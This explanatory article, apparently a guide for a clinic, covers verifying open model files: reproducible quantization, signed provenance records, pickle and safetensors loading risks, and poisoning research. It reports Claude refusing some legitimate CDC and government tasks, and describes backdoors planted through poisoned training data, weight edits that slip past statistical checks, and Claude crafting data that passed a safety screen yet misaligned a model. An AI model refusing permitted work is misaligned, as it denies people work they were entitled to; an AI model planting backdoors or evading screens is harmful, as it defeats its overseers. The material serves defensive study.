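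The other setting concerns how the processor rounds. Many calculations have the form a × b + c. Some processors round after multiplying and again after adding, while others round only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, a and b are both 1.01, and c is −1.02. The product is 1.0201. Rounding it to 1.02 before adding c gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0001. In a quantized file, each block of weights shares a scale, which the program chooses by trying several and keeping the one with the smallest error. When two scales have nearly the same error, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the numbers in the file.

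A compiler option turns off the combined step. With that option, the ARM chip in an Apple computer and an x86 machine gave identical results for all four file types in one of the tests. The option barely affects quality. The score on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, went from 10.744 to 10.750, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make the option the default in llama.cpp was still undecided in September.

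On the ARM machine, the two settings reproduced only five of the eight files. Two of the three failures were harmless because the files differed from the originals in a few bytes that stood for the same numbers. The third file failed on both machines because an older release of llama.cpp was tailored during compilation to the computer that compiled it, and none of the six setups tested was close enough.

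Calibration data caused a separate problem. Before quantizing a model, many publishers run it on sample text to learn which weights matter most, and save the results in a file called an importance matrix. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one of these files from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but that changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. So a publisher who wants others to check a quantized model by rebuilding it has to supply the original matrix.

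Seven out of eight is a good result, and it shows that the obstacle is small and fixable for files like these. But the models were all recent and came from one unusually open publisher, whose own matrix was available for each of them, so the result can't be used to estimate how many GGUF files across the hub somebody could reproduce.

### What re-derivation would catch

Liu and Tsai found that even if the clinic's consultant repeats the conversion and 99.8% of the weights agree, an attacker could have hidden changes in the rest. Their statistical test had to tolerate the variation between legitimate conversions, which left room for about two million small changes across a model with 1.5 billion weights. Most such changes would do little. But with a few carefully chosen ones, each too small for the test to detect, they got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A similar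 attempt to make the model get a sum wrong failed, so the method has limits, but an attacker might still be able to change a word that matters in a patient summary.

Checking a random sample of the file is also a poor shortcut. If an attacker has changed m of the file's N blocks and the checker recomputes k blocks at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered block is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker changed 100, the checker would need to recompute roughly 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one. The fewer blocks the attacker changed, the larger the sample must be, and for a 95% chance of finding a single altered block, the checker would have to recompute nearly the whole file.

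An exact match avoids all this. If every honest conversion produces the same bytes, any difference means that someone departed from the stated method. Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a manifest of everything they used: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the build settings, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent volunteers or companies would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log. The clinic could look up its file there without repeating the conversion itself. A tool called ggufpacker already publishes such records for the files it makes, but for the rest of the hub the scheme is only a proposal.

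Re-derivation checks only the conversion, so it cannot detect a backdoor in the original weights. Researchers have also prepared weights that behave normally at full precision and maliciously only after quantization. Checking the conversion cannot catch this either, because the quantizer performed it correctly. The quantizer also chooses the importance matrix and often supplies the chat template. A signed manifest would show which ones went into the file, but someone would still have to examine them.

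Before quantizing, the publisher usually converts the developer's files to a full-size GGUF, a step people tend to overlook. Liu and Tsai reproduced that conversion exactly for the one repository they tried. Without this check, the comparison links the quantized file only to the publisher's copy of the weights, not to the developer's files.

### Bills of materials and build records

A signed manifest of inputs is one way to ship a model with a structured account of where it came from. Developers have also adapted two kinds of records used for ordinary software to AI.

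A bill of materials is an inventory. CycloneDX, an established standard from OWASP, has a version for machine learning that can list a model's components and datasets. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, an organisation with good inventories can quickly find every model that used it. But an inventory's reliability depends on the person who filled it in, and a signature on it shows who that was. CycloneDX doesn't require publishers to tie a quantized file to the importance matrix used to make it.

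SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, defines a build record, which is a signed statement of how a build system produced a file and from which inputs. The build system can issue this record automatically, which makes it harder for a developer to misreport what happened. Sigstore's contributors have a separate project that generates SLSA records for models built on GitHub or Google Cloud. According to Liu and Tsai, the format can hold all the settings they found missing, but publishers don't have to include them.

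Both standards are finished and in use for software. For models, the more ambitious schemes are still proposals. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data, through the weights and any quantized copy, to the running service and each of its answers. Sharif submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. A revision followed in August, and the original March version expired in October.

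For quantized models, the draft calls for the hashes of the source, the copy and the conversion program, along with the size of the error in each layer. Users would reject a copy whose errors were too large. That would catch a careless attacker, but Liu and Tsai's "hot" example is the kind of edit that stays within such limits. The program's hash also doesn't let somebody on a different kind of computer rebuild the copy.

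Records like these help only if someone acts on them. In March 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed a gate that every model would have to pass before an organisation used it. The gate would verify any signatures, check the file format, scan for malicious code and compare the publisher's claims with the organisation's rules. It would then allow the model, block it, or quarantine it for a person to review. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the files to a safer format.

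This position paper reports no results yet. The planned evaluation will measure how many attacks the gate stops, how long it takes and how often it holds up harmless models. People may switch the gate off if it holds up too many harmless models. Because so few publishers sign anything, a strict gate would quarantine most of what people download, and reviewers would have little more to go on than the account name.

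## Does a known developer make a model safe to use?

Suppose the clinic found MedLab's account through MedLab's own website, checked the signature, and now has the exact files MedLab released. The clinic still has to decide whether to let the model summarise patients' notes.

Because MedLab is a known developer, it has some reasons to make its model safe. A company that sells to hospitals loses customers if its model causes harm, and people can sue it or complain to a regulator. Outside researchers are also more likely to have tested a well-known developer's models.

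A known developer can also fix faults, whereas someone who downloads a model from an anonymous account may have nobody to report them to. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, refused some of its requests. The agency was using the general commercial version, not the one for government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government after learning of the problem.

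All this makes it more likely that MedLab tried to build a good model, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training, which MedLab itself may not know.

### How a developer can ship a backdoor unknowingly

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Planting harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning. Researchers used to measure it as a share of the data, which made large models look fairly safe. To poison even 0.1% of the data for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text), an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length.

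In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

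The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and successful attacks produced increases of more than 200.

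Gibberish is a narrow effect and easy to notice once it appears. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. So they haven't shown that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial assistant, but developers can no longer assume that a huge dataset will make a few bad documents harmless.

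Another of their experiments is closer to MedLab's situation, since MedLab fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights, using poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when trigger words were present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. MedLab could test such a model and honestly publish good results without knowing it was poisoned.

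### Why inspecting the data may not be enough

MedLab could test each new dataset before using it by training a small model on that dataset alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a way this check can fail. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists, it never answered in German.

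Then they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. Adding this clean data made the poisoning work. The resulting model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. In their simplified mathematical model, training mostly links the German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, so only the name can account for the German.

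Training on examples of cheating, in which a model exploits the way its work is graded, gave a similar result. Each example included an instruction that invited the cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time, about as often as an untrained one. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate under the same instruction rose to about 16%. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and the experiments used small language models, so it isn't clear how often this would happen by accident.

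Screening training data for harmful content can also fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which Claude wrote training data for a small research model and could practise against the safety screen. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still made the model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways.

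Researchers don't yet agree on how much poisoned data is too much, so developers have no general threshold below which it is harmless. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Strong defences had little effect on the attack, although it failed for some combinations of trigger and behaviour. In one of the German experiments, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the data was poisoned and disappeared when all of it was.

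### What backdoor tests can find

Someone who suspects a particular behaviour can search for inputs that trigger it, and software can automate part of the search. This works best if the trigger is a short fixed phrase and the behaviour is easy to recognise. It is much harder if the trigger is a topic or writing style, or if the behaviour is a small omission. Some methods try to remove a backdoor through further training, without finding the trigger, but Souly and colleagues say earlier studies are inconclusive about how well backdoors survive this.

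Routine testing is good at finding ordinary faults. If the clinic checks n randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 summaries.

A backdoor can easily escape the same test. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one note in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 notes has only about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker could also choose a phrase that never occurs in real notes and insert it later to activate the backdoor. A detector may find some backdoors, but no current test can show that a model has none.

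### Judging a model by its country

Because buyers can't read a model's intentions from its weights, some exclude developers by country instead. In the United States the argument is mostly about Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results from September 2025:

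- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- The same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards. The US models complied with 8%.
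- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

These are differences in how particular models behave, and none of them is a backdoor. How much they matter depends on how the model is used. Party narratives are unlikely to affect a summary of someone's blood pressure, and jailbreaks matter less if only the clinic's staff can use the model. Hijacking would matter a great deal if the model could send emails.

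In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That political conclusion goes well beyond a comparison of seven models. CAISI's later work suggests that models from one country can differ considerably. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's newer V4 model was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, but this finding concerns ability, not safety.

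There is still a reasonable case for considering the developer's country. A government may be able to compel a developer to cooperate in secret, and a foreign customer may have no practical way to sue. Since a backdoor would be so hard to find, a military buyer might not want to accept the risk. But this argument only identifies who might have the motive and power to tamper, which isn't evidence that anyone did. A domestic developer's model can also be poisoned if it is trained on the same public web.

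### The same developer's weights and API

For the clinic, whether it runs DeepSeek's weights itself or calls DeepSeek's API probably matters more than DeepSeek's nationality.

| Risk | Weights on the clinic's isolated server | DeepSeek's own API |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek receives the patient notes | No | Yes |
| A government obtains the notes through DeepSeek | No, because DeepSeek doesn't have them | Possible |
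| The model changes without the clinic's knowledge | No | Possible |
| The weights contain a bias or backdoor | Possible | Possible |
| Instructions hidden in a document mislead the model | Possible | Possible |

In early 2025 the governors of Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices, citing the harvesting of user data. That concern applies equally to the API, but not to a copy of the weights on a server with no outside connection. (The clinic would also have to make sure that loading the files doesn't run hidden code.) If an American or European cloud company hosts the weights, the notes go to that company, and the clinic should examine the company's contract and the laws that apply to the company.

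A local copy does leave the clinic with more work. Nobody else will filter harmful requests or replace a faulty version.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The difference between making a model and controlling the machine it runs on mattered in a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not safe for those uses.

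On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon did so in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the government's technical case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic was hostile in the press.

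The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted part of this. Once the Pentagon has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see the prompts. A new version is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's worry about hidden backdoors is consistent with the poisoning research, but it applies to every developer, so it isn't a reason to exclude only one.

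On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. It also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and were discussing work on its newer Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

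However, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. The majority pointed to government tasks that Claude had already refused. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views.

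In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. In her view, it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority's reasoning might apply to any supplier that can limit or withhold its service.

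The majority is right that training can make a model refuse a task, and a buyer should take that seriously. But this is also true of every developer, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Whether such restrictions count as a supply-chain risk is a legal question, and the two courts interpreted laws with different wording. The appeals court held that the law before it doesn't require malicious intent. Neither ruling relied on proof of a backdoor in Claude.

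For now, one designation is in force and a permanent injunction blocks the other (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision yet, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

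Some defence contractors may therefore have to report their use of Anthropic's products on government work, and stop using them there if the Pentagon tells them to. If the clinic had such a defence contract, it would have to comply whatever its own tests of Claude showed.

### Checks that identity cannot replace

Whichever developer the clinic chooses, it should test the model on the work the model will do. The Pentagon's evaluators, working without Anthropic's supervision, give Claude prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with people's. The clinic could do something similar with 300 old notes that its doctors have summarised. It would count missing allergies, wrong doses and also refusals, because the CDC's experience shows that a reputable model may refuse legitimate health work. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

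Even if the model missed no allergies in 300 notes, its true miss rate could still be close to 1%. That may be too high, so it would be safer to have ordinary software copy the allergy list directly from the patient's record.

The clinic should also limit what the model can do. CAISI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, websites and other material that an agent reads. At the clinic, those instructions might arrive in a referral letter. If the summariser can open only the current patient's notes and return text, it can't email anyone's records, even if it follows the attacker's instructions. Running the summariser under its own account, on a server without internet access, also limits what a malicious model could reach or send out.

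None of these limits will correct a bad summary, so the doctor needs the original notes close at hand.

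## Why can opening a model file run a program?

With some file formats, loading a model can run a program that someone has hidden in the file. The clinic has to load a model before testing it on 300 old notes, so the hidden program would run before the test began. This risk is a side effect of how frameworks, the software libraries people use to build and run models, save models to files.

### Why frameworks save whole objects

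While a model is running, its weights are in memory as tensors within a larger structure. In PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, each layer is a Python object that holds its tensors and settings, and the model is an object that holds the layers. A researcher who pauses training also wants to save the state of the training program, such as how many steps it has completed.

A plain list of numbers would not record which tensors share memory. In an example from PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second is a view of the even numbers in the first, so both use the same memory. If someone saves and reloads them together, doubling the numbers in the second tensor also changes the first, because PyTorch saves the connection as well as the numbers. Some language models need this because they use the same weights to process input words and to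 choose output words.

PyTorch's developers used pickle, Python's existing format for saving almost any Python object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that pickle spread because it was easy to use and popular libraries such as PyTorch relied on it. The paper found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle model in March 2025.

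A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive. One part holds the raw numbers, and a pickle called data.pkl describes how to build the object around them. PyTorch recommends saving only the state dict, a dictionary that lists the model's tensors by name, instead of the whole model. But PyTorch uses pickle for the dictionary too, so even a file that is supposed to hold only weights is in a format that can call functions.

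### A pickle is a list of instructions

A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Comments in Python's source code describe it as a program for a very simple machine, which is itself a piece of software inside Python. The machine follows the instructions in order and keeps its work on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. When it reaches the stop instruction, the item on top of the stack is the loaded object.

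For a number or a piece of text, an instruction puts the value on the stack. Pickle has no built-in instructions for a tensor, so the library that defines the tensor has to supply a function to rebuild it. When someone saves the tensor, pickle writes the function's name and its arguments (the values to pass to it) into the file. When someone loads the file, Python looks up the name and calls the function.

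Pickle saves only the function's name, not its code, so the function must already be on the user's computer. That isn't much of a restriction, because Python comes with functions that delete files, open network connections and run operating-system commands. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, loading will by default import any function or class named in the file.

The following pickle is complete and harmless. It is 29 bytes long, and all it does is print "Hello" on the screen.

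| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Looks up its print function | print |
| MARK | Marks where the arguments begin | print, mark |
| STRING 'Hello' | Adds the text | print, mark, 'Hello' |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything after the mark into one group | print, ('Hello') |
| REDUCE | Calls print with that group, so "Hello" appears | None |
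| STOP | Ends the loading and returns the top item | empty |

"None" is Python's value for nothing, which is what print returns. Print displays the word at the fifth instruction, before loading has finished and without anyone running a model. The file in this example doesn't contain a model.

A legitimate PyTorch file uses the same kind of instructions, but instead of print it names PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor. An attacker would name something more dangerous. The attacker can also include a working model, because another instruction removes the top item from the stack. The file can therefore call a function, discard the result and then build the real weights. The clinic would get a summariser that loads normally and works well.

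Pickle is more powerful than it looks. The machine itself can't do arithmetic, repeat a step or choose between two steps, but the functions it calls can.

Python's developers once tried to restrict pickle. Up to version 2.2, it checked whether a function was marked as safe to call during loading. The developers removed the checks in version 2.3. According to the source comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that untrusted pickles were safe, and no use of pickle justified the work. The documentation now warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." That advice is workable for people who load files they saved themselves, but much harder to follow for someone who downloads a model from a stranger.

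### What the hidden code can reach

The hidden code runs with all the permissions of the person who loads the model, because the operating system treats it as part of the Python program that person started. If the clinic's IT consultant loads the model from an administrator account, the code can do anything an administrator can. It could copy patient records, read saved passwords and the access keys for paid services, or install another program that stays on the server after the clinic deletes the model. Malicious pickles on Hugging Face have collected details about the computer, stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, according to Kellas and colleagues.

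A restricted account and a server without internet access help only if they are in place the first time anyone loads the model. If the consultant first tries the model on a laptop, the hidden code can reach whatever is stored there, which may include email and passwords for other clients.

Downloading a pickle, computing its hash or checking its signature doesn't run the code, because these steps only read the file's bytes. Python has a command that displays a pickle's contents, but it loads the file and so can run the code. For files from untrusted sources, Python's documentation recommends pickletools, which lists the pickle's instructions without running them.

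PyTorch now blocks most function calls in pickle files by default, and the safetensors format doesn't support them. But models can also run code without pickle.

### Python code in the repository

Some repositories include Python code openly. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running machine-learning models, contains the code for many common designs. If MedLab's model uses one of these designs, MedLab only needs to publish data files, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer. If MedLab has invented a new kind of layer, Transformers doesn't contain the code to compute it, so MedLab puts its own Python files in the repository.

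Transformers doesn't run those files unless the user agrees, usually by setting the trust_remote_code option to True. It then downloads them and runs them as ordinary Python, with the same permissions a malicious pickle would have. Even if the weights are in safetensors, the Python file beside them could steal passwords.

Publishers often include this option in the example command on a model's page. Someone who copies the command agrees to run the code, perhaps without knowing there is any. The fake Privacy Filter relied on a similar habit when its page told users to run loader.py. But Python files are at least readable text, so the consultant can examine them before loading the model. Pinning the commit then keeps later changes from reaching the clinic.

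PyTorch's security policy describes models as programs and recommends that developers distribute the weights separately from the Python code. A user could then get the code from a well-known library and only the weights, which are numbers, from the model's publisher.

PyTorch Hub lets users fetch a model with a single command. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The publisher keeps the model in a GitHub repository with a script called hubconf.py. When a user runs the command, PyTorch downloads the repository and runs its loading code. The PyTorch team keeps a list of models that publishers have submitted, but the command also accepts any other public repository. PyTorch Hub doesn't scan the code or check its integrity, so the user has to decide whether to trust the repository.

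### Keras layers and TensorFlow graphs

Model designers sometimes need a small calculation that no standard layer performs, such as squaring every input value. Keras, another framework, lets them write the calculation in Python and include it in the model as a Lambda layer.

If a Keras model includes a custom calculation, such as squaring its input, Keras has to save that calculation with the model. It may store it as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code. The file then contains the code itself, whereas a pickle would usually contain only a function's name. An attacker can replace the squaring with any Python code. Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, is meant to block such code. If the user turns it off, the attacker's code can run during loading.

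SavedModel, a format in Google's TensorFlow framework, stores a model's weights together with a graph of its calculations. The graph lists the operations and shows how numbers pass from one to the next. Other software can run the graph without the original Python code, so a company can, for example, put the model on a server that doesn't use Python.

Most operations in a graph do mathematics, but TensorFlow also has functions that let a model access files and the network. Digregorio and colleagues cite an attack called TensorAbuse, which used these legitimate functions to access files and send network messages during inference (when the model processes its input). The clinic might see nothing wrong when loading a tampered SavedModel, which could then save a copy of every note it summarised.

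TensorFlow's developers warn that loading untrusted SavedModels is unsafe. Kellas and colleagues write that attackers could abuse the format in certain settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack. Pickle is a greater concern for the clinic because researchers have found many malicious pickle files.

### Pickled data sent over a network

An attacker can also exploit pickle without persuading anyone to download a model. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source software for controlling robots, had such a flaw. A large model can need more computing power than a robot carries, so LeRobot lets users split the work between two computers. As SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* explains, a program on the robot sends the robot's observations to a server with a graphics processor, and the server sends back actions.

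The two programs used pickle for some of their messages. According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the flaw's entry in the official catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the programs unpickled data received over an unencrypted network connection without checking who had sent it. Anyone who could reach the server could send it a pickle and run code on it. The program on the robot had the same weakness.

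VulnCheck published the record on 23 April 2026 and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. A day later, CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack existed but listed no real attacks. The official record lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists versions before 0.6.0, which suggests that 0.6.0 contains a fix.

The clinic could easily create the same problem itself. Suppose the consultant writes a program for the reception computers that sends notes to the summariser as pickles. If malware infects one of those computers, the malware can send a malicious pickle and take over the server, even though the server has no internet connection. The notes and summaries are only text, so the program could use JSON, a common text format for data, instead. Python's documentation says that loading untrusted JSON doesn't by itself let an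 attacker run code.

### The trade-off between convenience and safety

Digregorio and colleagues compare file formats in two ways. Code-based formats such as pickle save a model as code objects, while data-based formats describe it with data such as JSON. Self-contained files hold everything the framework needs to rebuild the model, while weights-only files hold the numbers but not the model's design.

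| File | How it represents the model | What the user needs besides the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whole PyTorch model | Code (pickle) | Nothing for standard parts, but the code for any custom ones |
| PyTorch state dict | Code (pickle) | The code that defines the model |
| Keras model | Data (JSON), sometimes with bytecode | Usually nothing |
| Keras weights | Data | The code that defines the model |
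| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data (a graph) | Nothing |

A self-contained file is convenient because the user can load a model, even an unusual one, with a single command. But if a format can describe anything a designer might invent, the software that loads it must be able to build almost anything, and an attacker can exploit that flexibility.

Software has much less to build when it loads a weights-only file in a data-based format, but the user still has to get the model's code from somewhere. The user is considerably safer if that code comes from an established library. The format adds very little protection when the code comes from the stranger who published the weights, because the stranger can put the malicious code there instead.

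A data-based format isn't enough to stop a model file from running a program, as Digregorio and colleagues showed with Keras. A Keras file describes the model's layers in JSON, which can't run anything by itself, but Keras looked up the names in that description to find the matching Python code. The researchers wrote a description that listed a Python function for starting other programs as if it were a layer, and Keras ran their command while loading the model. As with pickle, an attacker could choose a name and the software would call whatever function had that name. Keras 3.9 fixed this flaw by limiting the lookup to trusted modules.

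Google's security team responded to another of the researchers' reports by telling them that "models are code". This is a good rule for any format that can rebuild arbitrary Python objects, but some formats are much more limited. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, can save a complete model as JSON with no executable code in it. This works because all XGBoost models have the same basic structure, which the library already contains. But the JSON file leaves out some training settings, and XGBoost's developers recommend pickle to people who need to keep them.

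ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, allows only a fixed set of operations unless someone adds an external library, so an attacker can do much less with an ONNX file. However, many models from scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning, can't be converted to ONNX. The format is also better suited to running a model than to training it further.

Digregorio and colleagues suggest that these limits of restricted formats may matter less for large language models, because most people who download one only want to run it. If MedLab built its summariser by fine-tuning a well-known model, the clinic can probably get the code from Transformers and needs only data files from MedLab. A researcher who wants to try a new design the week it is released will more often have to run the developer's own code.

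## Which file formats and loading settings stop hidden code from running?

If the clinic can get the model's code from Transformers, it needs only numbers and a few text files from MedLab. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format for the numbers. A safetensors file has no place for instructions, so unlike a pickle, it can't make the computer call a function. Other formats and settings let a publisher include more than numbers while trying to keep code out, with mixed success.

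### Safetensors, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a file format in which the first 8 bytes give the size of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and location. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

Suppose MedLab publishes a toy model with a single tensor, w, a 2-by-2 grid holding the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. The four numbers take up 8 bytes of the 72-byte file.

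| Position | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0 to 7 | 38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header is 56 bytes long (38 is 56 in base 16) |
| Bytes 8 to 63 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` | Tensor w is a 2-by-2 grid of 16-bit numbers |
| Bytes 64 to 71 | 00 3C 00 40 00 42 00 44 | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The offsets count from the start of the data, not the file. Here the tensor starts at byte 0 and ends just before byte 8. The format allows no gaps or overlaps, so a second tensor would have to start at byte 8. The header can't be larger than 100 MB, which stops an attacker from tying up a computer with an enormous one.

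An attacker could still rename the tensor in the header to "os.system", which is Python's function for running operating-system commands. The clinic's software would load a tensor with that name without running the function, because it treats the name only as a label. The number type must come from a fixed list, and any extra notes in the header must be plain text.

The simple layout also makes loading faster, since software can find one tensor without reading the others. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, an early open language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds instead of 10 minutes.

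The protection covers only the safetensors file. A Python file in the same repository can still run if the user sets trust_remote_code to True. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle version in the repository for compatibility. Some fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 also come with a pickle that contains the training settings. The clinic doesn't need these files and shouldn't download them.

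Safetensors also does nothing about harmful weights. A backdoored model loads just as cleanly as a good one.

### What the auditors found

Software that reads a safe format can still have bugs. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with Hugging Face and Stability AI to have the security company Trail of Bits audit the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

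One of the more serious findings was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file, and some programs would then load the safetensors model while others loaded the Keras one. Checking a hash or signature wouldn't reveal this, because both programs would be reading the same bytes. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors made the PDF of their report double as a ZIP archive containing four such files. The library now rejects files with extra data.

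The clinic's software also determines what happens when a header lists the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects the file, Python's JSON reader keeps the second entry, and at least one other reader keeps the first. Hugging Face has since banned duplicate names, but it warns that other software may not enforce the ban. The auditors recommended replacing JSON with a stricter encoding, but the format still uses JSON.

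The auditors also found that Hugging Face's script for converting old models opened PyTorch files with the unrestricted pickle reader, so a malicious file could run its code during the conversion meant to make it safe. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. Anyone who has to convert an untrusted pickle should do it on an isolated machine with no credentials or other sensitive data.

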